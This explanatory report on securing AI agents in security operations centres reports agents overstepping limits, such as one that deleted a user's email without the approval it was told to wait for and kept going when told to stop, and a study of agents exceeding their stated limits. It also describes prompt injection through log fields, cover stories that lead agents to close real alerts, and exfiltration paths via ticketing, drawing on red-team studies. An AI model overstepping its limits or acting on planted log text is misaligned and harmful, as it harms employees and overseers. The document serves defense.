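Security agents are unusually exposed to prompt injection. To reach an office assistant, an attacker has to get text into a document or web page and hope the assistant opens it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that a SOC's logs record attackers' activity by design. The SIEM stores the usernames attackers try, the web addresses they request and their browsers' user-agent strings, all of which the attackers choose. A single request can therefore carry both an attack and text meant to convince the agent that the attack is harmless. File names and phishing emails can do the same.

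Attacker-controlled text can survive processing by a real company's systems. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster for the hacker conference DEF CON, catalogues the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM and tests whether text in them steers the agents built on it. Possible results include suppressed detections, decoy investigations and tool calls directed by the attacker.

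### Tracing the paths through six tools

Suppose the travel agent has the six tools in the table. The identity system provides two, one for looking up accounts and one for disabling them.

| Tool | Text an attacker could write | Private data it holds | Can it act or send data out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIEM search | Attempted usernames, web addresses | Who logged in, when and from where | No |
| EDR query | File names, commands | What runs on each laptop | No |
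| Identity lookup | The name of a newly registered device | Phone numbers, group memberships | No |
| Ticketing | Requests that arrive by email | Past cases | Yes, it emails updates to every address on a ticket |
| Team chat | Messages from a hijacked account | Staff conversations | Only to staff |
| Account disabling | None | None | Yes, it locks people out |

If the agent asks the employee over chat whether the Singapore login was theirs, an intruder who controls the account may answer instead.

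A data leak needs an entry point for the attacker's text, a store of private data and a way out. One path that joins all three runs like this:

Security tools that are safe separately can leak data when an agent uses them together. For example, an agent runs a SIEM search that returns text written by an attacker. Influenced by that text, the agent looks up a phone number in the identity tool, then adds an outside address to a ticket. The ticketing tool then emails the phone number to that address.

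The agent's credentials permit each of these calls. The SIEM's vendor wouldn't find the problem by testing its search tool, because the harm happens in the ticketing system. The ticketing vendor wouldn't find it either, because an update containing a phone number is ordinary.

Five of the six tools can bring in an attacker's text, the same five hold private data, and only ticketing can send data outside the company. That makes 5 × 5 × 1 = 25 combinations of entry point, store and exit. Only the combination that uses ticketing for all three stays within a single vendor's product.

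Removing one permission can eliminate every unsafe combination. If the company lets the agent update tickets but not add outside addresses, no exit remains and the number of combinations falls to zero, while the agent loses very little. Removing the identity lookup instead would leave 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 combinations, and the agent could no longer check whether the Singapore login came from a known device. It is therefore better to remove permissions from the role that the fewest tools can fill, which in a SOC is usually the exit. The number of combinations can also rise without any change to the agent. If a manager invites an outside consultant into the chat channel, chat becomes a second exit and the 25 combinations become 50.

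Some harms need fewer parts, and an attacker can lock out an innocent employee with only a way to get text to the agent and the agent's power to disable accounts. Withdrawing that power ends the risk. Hiding an attack takes even less, because the planted text only has to persuade the agent that the alert is harmless. The agent has to read logs, so preventing this means withdrawing the agent's permission to close alerts, but closing alerts is the main job many companies want an agent to do.

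Testing the tools against each other is a larger task. With six tools, there are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs in which one tool's output can lead to a call to another. Only two of these, lookup then disable and the reverse, stay within one vendor's product. The other 28 cross between vendors, and each vendor tests only its own tools. Many pairs are harmless because the first tool's output, such as a confirmation that an account is disabled, carries no outside text. But there are 120 possible chains of three different tools, and a real investigation may use longer chains.

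### When a minor tool passes on major privileges

A scenario in the Five Eyes guidance shows why a tool's own risk rating can mislead. A company sets up an agent to approve purchases and deal with suppliers. To avoid friction, the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to gain the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every change.

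The scenario is hypothetical, but the reasoning applies to a SOC. A reviewer who considers a tool alone would probably approve it in minutes if it only looks up whether a network address is known to be malicious. But its answers go to an agent that may be able to disable accounts, so the company should rate each tool by the most harmful thing the agent could do after reading its output. ASD's ACSC and its partners also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A SOC agent with access to the identity system hardly qualifies, so a company that runs one is going beyond that advice and needs stronger limits to justify it.

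A flaw disclosed in 2026 exposed OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to attack through its logs. According to PointGuard AI's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw Creates Indirect Prompt Injection Risk*, the program copied parts of incoming connection requests into its logs without filtering them, so anyone who could send a request could write text that an AI might later read while debugging. The developers released a fix that cleans and shortens the copied values. PointGuard AI sells AI security products, but it describes the flaw modestly, as an injection risk rather than an immediate takeover.

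*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) describes a more serious case involving Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. An attacker inserted a prompt into an extension for a popular code editor, instructing the AI to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts. As in the procurement scenario, the attacker tampered with a component near the agent and relied on the agent's access to carry out the attack.

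Neither case involved a SOC agent working across several vendors' products. An experiment in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* comes closer to the leak path through the six tools. When a user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, a single poisoned email made a group of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o leak server login keys more than 80% of the time. An assistant would ordinarily have permission both to summarize email and to read files.

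### How often planted text works

Five recent experiments put misleading text into logs or alerts and counted how often models went along with it. Pandey and Bhujang had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, label synthetic log entries, summarize them and recommend a response. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, a fifth of them adversarial. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested an AI tool that summarizes network security logs. Shah gave models tools for running commands and intercepted every command before it could do anything. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company of 200 people with 35 log sources and let Google's models close alerts.

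| Experiment | Models | What the text was meant to cause | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | GPT-4o mini | A wrong label, summary or recommendation | 26.6% on average with no defenses, 11.8% with the strongest |
| Karanjai and colleagues | Three production models | Hidden activity, false alarms, leaks or hijacked output | 83.4% on average with no defenses; 8.4% remained after layered ones |
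| Emerging Evaluations Project | Five open models | A compromised log summary | 16.1% of 2,250 runs |
| Shah | Eight models with command tools | Running the planted command | 0% to 86.2%, depending on the model |
| Canale | Gemini 4 and the smaller flash-lite | Closing the alert for a real attack | Gemini 4: 17% on the first try; flash-lite: 22%, rising to 56% within eight |

These rates can't be meaningfully averaged because the tasks, models and attacks differ too much. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, crude commands to ignore previous instructions never got a malicious entry labeled benign. False claims of authority, such as a note supposedly from a SOC administrator, succeeded 68% of the time against a model with no defenses. Marking the log fields as untrusted data cut that to 15%. When the researchers also forced the model to choose from a fixed set of labels, the rate was 33%, so a correctly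 formatted answer is not evidence of sound judgment.

Summaries were the weakest point. Text that imitated the log's structure corrupted 96% of them without defenses and 38% with the strictest format. The corrupted summaries usually omitted the attack or played it down and rarely called the entry benign, so a monitor that looked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of them. These results suggest testing summaries at least as rigorously as verdicts, although many teams treat an AI summary as the safe first step because the model takes no action.

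Shah's results varied widely by model. Shah tested each model five times on each of 32 planted texts. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials on harmless logs, so part of its problem was that it readily ran anything that looked like a repair step. Even Sonnet ran other dangerous commands that it came up with itself in 19.4% of the attack trials. The cloud vendors' input filters that examined this text caught at most one of the 32, although they recognized the same text outside a log.

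Training a model for security work doesn't necessarily make it more resistant to injected instructions. In *CT0* (2026), a small security-specialized model made the tool call requested by the injected text in 14 of 89 attacks, compared with 7 for a general model of similar size. The sample is small and the true difference could be close to zero, but the results don't support the idea that a security model is safer.

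The largest test of agents in general was a public contest, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. A successful attack had to cause a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation before they wrote their text, which real attackers usually can't, so the organizers treat these rates as an upper bound for a single attempt. But attackers can try repeatedly, and successes in the contest grew roughly in line with the number of attempts.

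### Whether stronger models will solve the problem

Most of the models in these tests are now at least a generation old, and newer ones resist prompt injection far better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts as 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. On a single attempt against Opus 5, the chance was 0.2%. Anthropic called the later Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of this kind. If this trend continues, a company might reasonably ask why it should redesign its agent instead of waiting for the next model.

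One reason is that progress is uneven across models. In the same comparison, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, ten times as often as on Opus 5. For the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate was 43.9%. A team that switches models to save money could therefore lose most of its protection even if its own code stays the same. Results also depend on the setting, so a SOC can infer little about one kind of agent from a good score in another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

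Attackers also get stronger models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI agents to search for injections in 100 scenarios, where the goal was to trigger a harmless but unrelated tool call. When the attacker was one of Google's smaller Gemini models, Gemini 4 resisted 150 attempts in every scenario. When the attacker was Gemini 4 itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios, and in 66% when the attacker had up to 320 attempts. Three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in only 1% of scenarios. The researchers turned off Google's outside filters, so the Gemini models might do better in a finished product. Their attacker also saw how close each attempt came to succeeding, while someone writing into a company's logs normally gets no such feedback. The intruder in the travel case gets some feedback, because a session that still works suggests that nobody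 has disabled the account.

A model that resists injected commands could also still be misled by false evidence. In Canale's simulation, plain instructions in log fields changed none of Gemini 4's verdicts. But when the attacker switched to cover stories, such as a note that a team had authorized the work or a ticket number offered as justification, Gemini 4 closed 17% of the attacks it had previously caught. Telling a model to treat every field as data doesn't prevent this, because the cover stories are false data and contain no instructions to refuse. Human analysts fall for such stories too, although they can look up the ticket.

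An agent with access to the ticketing system can look it up as well. The best argument for connecting several vendors' tools is that evidence from one product can expose a cover story planted in another. Canale found that linking signals about the same people, devices and services raised detection of attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems from 62% to 81%, with the same limit on false alarms. In the full version of the system, cover stories did not hide any of the seven attacks tested, because each attack also raised an alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven attacks is a small sample, but the result supports letting an agent read data from many tools while tightly limiting the actions it can take.

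Stronger resistance to injected instructions can also mean losing information. *SecFid* describes models that stay safe by silently dropping any text that looks like an instruction. In one of its examples, a model translating product reviews leaves out the injected sentence. A security agent that did this would discard evidence, since a log entry containing instructions to an AI is one of the clearest signs of an attack.

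Schneier believes prompt injection can't be prevented in the general case. Whether or not he is right, attackers who can write to the logs as often as they like can keep trying, so even a 0.2% failure rate is hard to accept for an action that locks out employees. A better model makes each attack path harder to use, but removing a permission the path depends on closes it regardless of what the model does.

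### Designs that break the paths

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, concludes that the field has built agents that can act but not agents with bounded authority. Four designs can provide some of those limits, but each has a drawback.

**Separating reading from acting.** ASD's ACSC recommends distinct roles for agents that read and agents that act. In the travel case, a reading agent would search the SIEM and the EDR but have no tool that changes anything. It would pass on a short form with an account number, a verdict from a fixed list and references to the evidence. A second agent, or an ordinary program, would act on the form without seeing the raw logs. An attacker can't pass a written command through a field that accepts only an account number, but the form can still carry a wrong verdict, as Pandey and Bhujang's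 fixed labels showed. The design therefore protects against planted commands better than against missed attacks. The acting agent also doesn't receive any detail that doesn't fit the form. If it needs more information, it has to send the case back, which takes time during an attack.

**Tracking untrusted data.** A stricter design tracks each piece of data through the task. wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines* describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in which one trusted model writes the plan and an ordinary program carries it out. The program checks what each value may be used for, and this check doesn't depend on the model noticing anything suspicious. For example, a phone number from the identity system could carry a label that allows it in internal tickets but not in outside email.

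Tracking suits a SOC agent less well than an office assistant. An assistant can often plan its work before it opens an untrusted document, but an investigator decides what to do next by reading the evidence. A fixed plan would make the agent more like a SOAR playbook and give up some of the freedom that Anthropic's team found useful. All five reading tools in the example can carry an attacker's text, so if the company forbids any action based on untrusted data, the agent can do almost nothing. Somebody therefore has to write exceptions. A sensible exception would let the agent propose disabling an account only after the identity system confirms that the login happened. Writing and maintaining such rules for every tool is likely to be the main expense.

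**Allow-lists of tools.** An allow-list names the tools, and ideally the versions, that an agent may use, and the program refuses everything else. It is the cheapest of the four designs and would stop an agent from adding a new, unreviewed connector. It does not prevent misuse of permitted tools, which at any SOC would include the ticketing system. Entries should therefore name specific operations, for example allowing "update a ticket" but not "add an outside address". The list also needs regular review, because an outdated one can leave an agent with more access than anyone intended.

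Shah's experiment shows why the program, rather than the prompt, should enforce the list. When told to investigate without carrying out any fixes, most of the models never or almost never ran the planted command, but Llama still ran it in 30.0% of trials. An agent without a command tool can't run the command at all, though a person or another program then has to make the repair.

A gateway can check the order of calls as well as each call alone. For example, it could block any email to an outside address once a task has read from the identity system. To do this, it has to keep a record of which calls belong to each task, so every tool must be connected through it. Such a rule will sometimes block legitimate work, such as when an outside incident-response firm urgently needs an employee's details. A person can approve exceptions, but that adds a delay.

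Canale measured the trade-off of a similar check on verdicts. A fixed rule outside the model let Gemini 4 close an alert only if the detection system's risk score was below 0.9 and the model stated at least 90% confidence. Over three simulated two-day periods, the rule stopped the model from hiding four attacks from analysts but added 2.5 false alarms a day. Most SOCs would surely accept that trade. In three new simulations, though, the model still hid four of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict.

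The rule's confidence test also turned out to be fragile. When Canale replaced Gemini with small models trained for the task, every answer came with a stated confidence of 90%, so the test filtered nothing and only the risk score still protected the attacks. A gateway rule is safer when it relies on facts from the tools, such as which account is involved and where an email is going, than when it relies on the model's stated confidence.

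## Identity, inventory and records across tools

A gateway can check the order of an agent's calls only if each call can be traced to a specific agent and task. An investigator needs the same information after a mistake. Tracing a call starts with the credential, because a vendor's product identifies its callers by their credentials.

### Three ways an agent can hold access

Suppose the travel alert is a false alarm because the employee was in Lyon all morning, using a VPN that runs through Singapore. The agent misreads the EDR's result and disables the account at 9:47, just before the employee was going to run the payroll. An investigator now has to find out what happened.

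The agent could have gotten its access in any of three ways. An analyst, here called Marie Durand, may have lent it her own login. *Back to the Future*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2026, describes this as common. The agent may instead use a shared service account, which is an account for programs, with the same key that the company's scripts and SOAR playbooks use. Or it may have its own identity and use it to request credentials that last only minutes.

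| Log | Borrowed login | Shared service account | Own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIEM | M. Durand searched the sign-ins | soc-automation searched the sign-ins | triage-agent searched the sign-ins |
| EDR | M. Durand looked up the laptop | soc-automation looked up the laptop | triage-agent looked up the laptop |
| Identity system | M. Durand disabled the account | soc-automation disabled the account | triage-agent disabled the account |
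| Ticketing | M. Durand opened the ticket | soc-automation opened the ticket | triage-agent opened the ticket |
| Team chat | Message from M. Durand | Message from "SOC bot" | Message from triage-agent |
| Can an investigator tell agent from person? | Only from indirect clues | Probably, but not which program acted | Yes, unless someone else used the credential |

If the agent borrowed Durand's login, the investigator would start by asking her why she disabled the account. The logs may contain clues, such as five queries in three seconds or a server's network address, but the address doesn't help if the agent runs on Durand's laptop. She can't prove that she didn't do it, and a dishonest analyst could blame the agent for their own actions. This arrangement lacks non-repudiation, the property that people can't credibly deny what they did. NIST warns that agents running commands under a user's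 authorization undermine it.

An action taken through the shared account probably came from a program, which could be the agent, a playbook or an old script. It could also have come from a person, since NIST points out that anyone who obtains a static API key can use it. People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A shared key also makes the agent hard to stop on its own, because revoking the key stops every playbook that uses it.

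An agent with its own identity gets access in several steps:

1. The company registers the agent and decides what it may do in each product.
2. When the agent's program starts, the platform running it verifies which program it is and issues it a cryptographic identity. SPIFFE is an open framework for this.
3. Before querying the EDR, the program exchanges that identity for an access token. The token works only for the EDR, permits only reading and expires after, say, ten minutes.
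4. The EDR checks the token and logs the agent's name with the query.

A thief could still use a stolen token until it expires. NIST recommends adding a method such as DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession), which requires the caller to also prove that it holds a private key, so a copied token is useless without that key.

Some products accept only long-lived keys. If each agent has its own key, the product's log still shows which agent acted, and the company can revoke one key without stopping anything else.

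ASD's ACSC and its Five Eyes partners recommend that each agent have its own keys or certificates and prove its identity again before every privileged call. They warn against systems that check permissions only at startup. In one of their hypothetical cases, an attacker compromises a scheduling component that a customer support agent uses. The agent keeps relying on old permission decisions, so the attacker can reach account-management functions that should have required a new check.

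Giving an agent its own identity does not always reveal who caused an action. The identity system logs which credential a caller used, so an attacker who steals the agent's credential will appear under the agent's name. If text planted in a log the agent reads leads it to disable an account, the identity system will correctly record that the agent did it, but not who planted the text.

### Naming the agent and whoever it acts for

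The entry "triage-agent disabled the account" also leaves out why the agent was working on that account. An analyst may have asked it to investigate, or an alert may have started it.

When an agent acts on someone's behalf with authority that person has delegated, the log has to name both of them. In the earlier patching example, a log naming only the agent would show that it deleted the firewall logs but would not identify the insider who asked, while a log naming only the insider would wrongly suggest that the insider had permission to delete them. Two industry coalitions made a similar point to NIST about agents that carry out transactions. They want logs with a "clear differentiation between human intent and agent execution" (Kotz, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*).

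When no person requested the agent's action, the record should name the trigger. In the travel case, it should give the alert number and the SIEM rule that raised the alert, including the rule's version and owner. Otherwise, an investigator who traces a series of wrongful lockouts to the agent could miss that a badly written rule started all of them.

Recording both parties also allows a stricter permission check. If Durand asks the agent to disable an account, the system can require that both she and the agent have permission to do so. The insider in the patching example had no right to delete the firewall logs, so this check would have stopped the agent. But when an alert starts the task, the agent's permissions are the only limit, because an alert has none.

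Delegation gets harder to track when one agent passes work to another. The second agent should get no more authority than the task needs, and the record should still show who started the chain. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents delegate without approval only if each grant has an expiry time and is recorded. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification for carrying delegation details along a chain of people and agents so that authority narrows at each step. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* finds that today's frameworks can handle simple agent scenarios but that delegated authority still raises complex long-term questions.

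### One identifier for the whole task

A trace is a linked record of every model call, tool call and approval in one task. When the travel alert arrives, the agent's program creates a random identifier and attaches it to every step that follows. Each step also gets its own number and the number of the step that caused it. The investigator might find that step 7 disabled the account and that step 6, a model call, requested it. The input to step 6 would include the EDR result from step 3, so the investigator could check whether the EDR reported the VPN and the model failed to account for it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring software, gives programs a common way to record traces and pass identifiers to each other.

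InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* shows how agents can pass along such an identifier. It describes a system of specialized agents that defends a large telecom operator's 5G network. The agents send each other tasks through A2A. The published message shows the general structure, not the operator's exact internal format. The right-hand column adapts that message to the travel alert.

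| Field | Published example | Travel alert |
|---|---|---|
| `trace_id` | An identifier that stays with the task | The identifier created when the alert arrived |
| `task_id` | A dated number for this request | A number for the request to disable the account |
| `from_agent`, `to_agent` | `triage.v3`, `detection_engineering.v2` | The reading agent and the acting agent |
| `intent` | `synthesize_detection` | `disable_account` |
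| `context_refs` | MCP addresses for a network component and 14 days of detections | MCP addresses for the sign-in and the laptop |
| `payload` | The observation, a novelty score of 0.92 and a 90-second deadline | The account number, verdict and deadline |
| `constraints` | Requirements such as a false positive rate of at most 0.5% | Any conditions on the action |

The version numbers in the agents' names let an investigator see whether a mistake began with an update. The receiving agent's MCP calls, the safety review and the final deployment are all in the same trace. When an agent queries the operator's equipment inventory, the call also carries a SPIFFE identity, which the MCP server uses to decide what the agent may see.

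A security team that copies this format should make three changes. First, it should add a field for the person who made the request, which is essential when an analyst starts the task but matters less when network data does. Second, it should make sure the trace identifier reaches the tool along with the agent's identity, since the sample MCP call leaves the identifier out. Third, it should keep a copy of the result in the trace, since the message contains addresses for the evidence instead of copies. InfoQ notes that using addresses keeps messages small and lets agents see changes to the inventory immediately, but if the laptop's record changes before the investigation, its address will no longer lead to what the agent saw.

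The operator's agents work with internal systems, so the operator can require each system to pass on the identifier. A company that buys its SIEM, EDR and identity system from different vendors often can't. If the identity system has no place for the identifier, the trace ends when the call reaches that system. For example, the company's trace might show a successful request to disable an account at 9:47:02, while the vendor's log shows that triage-agent disabled the account at the same time, under the vendor's own request number. An investigator can match the two records by name and time if the agent is handling few alerts, but this is less reliable if it is working on forty at once.

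The trace also doesn't show what happened inside the vendor's product. If the EDR returned hour-old data from a cache, for example, the company's trace may contain only the outdated result. ASD's ACSC warns that tools may operate outside the part of the system that the company monitors. Four measures can narrow the gap:

- The agent's program can save the vendor's request number, if the response includes one.
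- It can write the trace identifier into a comment field, such as the reason for disabling the account.
- It can request a separate token for each task and save the token's number, if the vendor's logs show that number too.
- Before buying a product, the company can ask whether it accepts trace identifiers and includes them in exported logs.

### What a usable record contains

ASD's ACSC gives a hypothetical example of what happens without a connected record of what agents did. Planning, retrieval and execution agents work together on a task such as approving payments or updating records, and the result is wrong. Because their logs are fragmented and their reasoning is hard to follow, the company can't tell which component or design choice caused the error. It then struggles to explain the outcome, assign responsibility or show that it followed the rules.

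The same could happen in the travel case. The EDR connector may have returned outdated data, the reading agent may have misread good data, or its short form may have had no field for the VPN. Each cause needs a different fix. Rerunning the case may not show which cause was responsible, because an agent can act differently even when the prompts appear identical, so the company has to record the evidence as the agent works.

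| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Trace identifier, step number and parent step | Which events belong together and what led to each one |
| Start and end times | What happened first, and whether data was out of date |
| Agent identity and version | Which program acted |
| Model version and instruction version | Whether an update changed its behavior |
| Person or trigger | Who or what started the task |
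| Credential number and permissions, never the secret itself | Why the product allowed the call |
| Tool, operation and exact arguments | What the agent asked for |
| Result, or a reference to a saved copy | What evidence the agent had |
| Vendor's request number | Where to look in the vendor's logs |
| Rule decision or human approval, with what the approver saw | Who or what let the action proceed |
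| Outcome and any reversal | Whether the action succeeded and when somebody undid it |

The model's explanation of its verdict is worth keeping, but investigators shouldn't assume it accurately describes how the model reached that verdict. ASD's ACSC recommends looking for differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. If the model writes that it confirmed the laptop's location but the trace contains no EDR query, the explanation is wrong.

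Keeping all this can produce very large logs, because each model call usually includes everything gathered so far. If an investigation makes ten tool calls with results of equal length, a log of every complete model input contains 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 results' worth of text. Storing each result once and referring to it afterwards takes only 10. For *n* tool calls, the ratio is (*n* + 1)/2, so logging complete inputs for an investigation with 40 calls would take 20.5 times as much space. Anthropic's security agent averages about 900 tool calls a day, so the extra storage can become expensive. Investigators also have to find one misread line among dozens of copies. ASD's ACSC recommends storage-efficient logging that doesn't lose critical information. Storing each result once does this better than deleting old traces early, since a company may discover a missed attack months later.

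These records are also sensitive. They contain employees' phone numbers and movements, and may contain text that an attacker wrote for the next AI that reads them. The company should restrict who can open them, and any agent that summarizes them needs the same protections as one that reads the original logs.

### Keeping the agent away from its own logs

An agent that can edit its logs can destroy evidence of its own mistakes. An attacker could also plant text that tells the agent to delete entries as part of routine cleanup. ASD's ACSC recommends isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

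A gateway that the agent doesn't control should preferably create the records; otherwise, the program around the model should. Either should send them to a store that accepts new entries but not changes. A hash chain can reveal later tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and each record's hash, *hₙ*, also covers the previous one: *hₙ* = H(*rₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*), where *rₙ* is the new record and H is the hash function. Changing an old record then changes every hash after it. The company should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere, since an intruder who controls the whole store could recalculate the chain.

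A hash chain shows whether someone changed a record, but a record can be false or incomplete from the start. Working across several vendors' products helps because each vendor keeps its own log. If the agent's trace leaves out a call that disabled an account, the identity system's log should still contain it. This works only if the agent has no administrator rights over that log.

The company will probably store its security agents' records in the SIEM, which is one of the tools the agents use. The agents should therefore be able to search the SIEM but not delete data, shorten retention periods or turn off detection rules. Alerts about an agent's own behavior should go directly to a person, because a compromised agent could otherwise close them.

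### A register of every agent

None of this helps with an agent the security team doesn't know exists, so the company needs a register that lists each agent's owner, purpose, tools, permitted operations, credentials and retirement date. The travel agent's entry should say "read sign-ins and disable non-administrator accounts" rather than just "identity system", so that a reviewer can compare it with the agent's real permissions. The owner should be a named person with a deputy, since a team name can stay on the register after everyone who understood the agent has left.

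ASD's ACSC recommends checking the register against live agents regularly and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. In practice, this means comparing the register, the credentials in each product, and the callers in recent logs.

- A caller that isn't on the register may be an unapproved agent or an intruder.
- A credential with no registered agent may be left over from an old pilot.
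- A registered agent with no recent calls may be unused or broken. If it is broken, somebody should check whether alerts are going uninvestigated.

This comparison can miss an agent that uses an analyst's login, because all three lists would appear to show a person. NIST acknowledges that agents running on local user accounts are hard to track in a central record. To find them, the company would have to look for coding agents on laptops and for analyst accounts that seem to work faster than a person could.

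In February 2026, Microsoft described ten misconfigurations that its security researchers repeatedly see in agents built with low-code tools, which let people create software with little programming. The examples on the right apply them to a SOC.

| Microsoft's misconfiguration | How it might appear in a SOC |
|---|---|
| 1. Sharing with the whole company or broad groups | Any employee can ask the agent about a colleague's logins |
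| 2. No authentication | Anyone with the link can use the agent |
| 3. Risky direct web requests | The agent contacts the EDR directly and bypasses the gateway |
| 4. Email that could leak data | The model chooses who receives a ticket update |
| 5. Dormant agents, actions or connections | Last year's phishing pilot still accepts requests |
| 6. Running on the maker's login | Every action appears under one analyst's name |
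| 7. Passwords or keys in the agent's definition | Anyone who can read the instructions can copy the EDR key |
| 8. MCP tools that nobody maintains or reviews | A test connection to the identity system is still active |
| 9. No instructions for a model that chooses its own steps | The agent has tools but no defined task |
| 10. No active owner | Nobody updates the agent when a SIEM rule changes |

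These problems often occur together. In Microsoft's example, a support employee builds a help desk agent, connects it to an internal database through MCP and turns off authentication because only colleagues will use it. The agent has more than half of the ten problems. Microsoft doesn't report how many agents it examined or how common each problem was, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of risk. Many of the suggested fixes, such as sharing agents with fewer people, moving keys to secure storage and giving every agent an active owner, work on any platform. But the ready-made searches, including one for published agents that nobody has used for 30 days, run in Microsoft Defender, so a company that runs an agent on its own servers will probably have to write similar checks.

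A SOC agent that runs on its maker's login is especially risky because analysts often have powerful access. Everyone who uses the agent gets its maker's permissions, so a junior analyst could disable an account by asking an agent that a senior analyst built. When the maker leaves, the company will normally disable their login, and the agent may stop investigating alerts without anyone noticing. An agent with its own credential would keep running after its owner left, but with nobody responsible for it. Microsoft recommends giving such agents a new owner or retiring them.

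A retirement date forces the company to decide whether it still needs the agent. Microsoft suggests first restricting an unused agent and assessing what depends on it, since other people or programs may still call it. The company then has to revoke the agent's credentials in every vendor's product, because its old key might still work in the identity system after the program is deleted. SCIM, a standard for managing identities across systems, could help automate this where the products support it. The company should keep the agent's logs after retiring it, because investigators may need them later.

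### The state of the standards

Many of the standards for controlling access already exist, but NIST has yet to produce a full guide to applying them to agents. As a first step, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper in February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to test how existing standards work for agents, followed by a practical guide based on commercially available products. Security agents are one of three possible use cases, and the paper rates their risk as elevated because they handle sensitive data.

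The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session on NIST's next steps. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" for "super intelligence". It has a summary of the comments and a resource hub, but still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". NIST also published a blog post in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

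More general guidance on tokens is further along. On September 15, NIST (2026) published final recommendations for protecting identity and access tokens. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). They are aimed at federal agencies and cloud providers, but a company could use them to review how its own agents get access.

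Booth and colleagues describe OAuth as MCP's main authorization method for tool connections and note that MCP follows the draft OAuth 2.1 standard. Newer specifications aim to fill some of the remaining gaps. For example, Rich Authorization Requests allow more precise permissions than traditional tokens, and AuthZEN gives products a standard way to ask an outside service for a permission decision. A company could use such a service to apply the same rules across several vendors' products, if the products support it.

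Logging has received less attention in this work. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can keep tamper-proof records of their actions and intent, and how to link those actions to human authorization. But the standards they list for the project cover tool connections, identity and access, and none defines an audit record for agents. OpenTelemetry can help a company's own programs share trace identifiers, but the company still has to decide what evidence to keep and get each vendor to supply its part.

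## Limits on what an agent may do without a person

An action limit is a rule about what an agent may do without a person, enforced by software outside the model. A complete trace can show why the agent disabled the payroll employee's account at 9:47, but it doesn't restore the employee's access. An action limit can stop a call to disable an account before it reaches the identity system. "Never disable an administrator's account" is an action limit if the agent's credential can't disable administrators, or if a gateway refuses the call. If the rule appears only in the agent's prompt, it is an instruction that works only when the model obeys it.

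### Why an instruction is not a limit

Agents break instructions even when nobody is attacking them. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction to wait apparently dropped out of the model's working memory. The agent started deleting email and kept going when she told it to stop. A read-only credential would have prevented the deletions even after the instruction was lost.

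In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep their limits. They gave agents 286 tasks in ten fields, such as office work and finance, and set the limits only in ordinary language, so the forbidden actions remained technically possible. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% for one setup using GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one using GLM-5.3. More reasoning effort made almost no difference. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when exposed to malicious text (17.6%). The tasks were based on real cases in which agents had overstepped, so the rate in routine work is probably lower.

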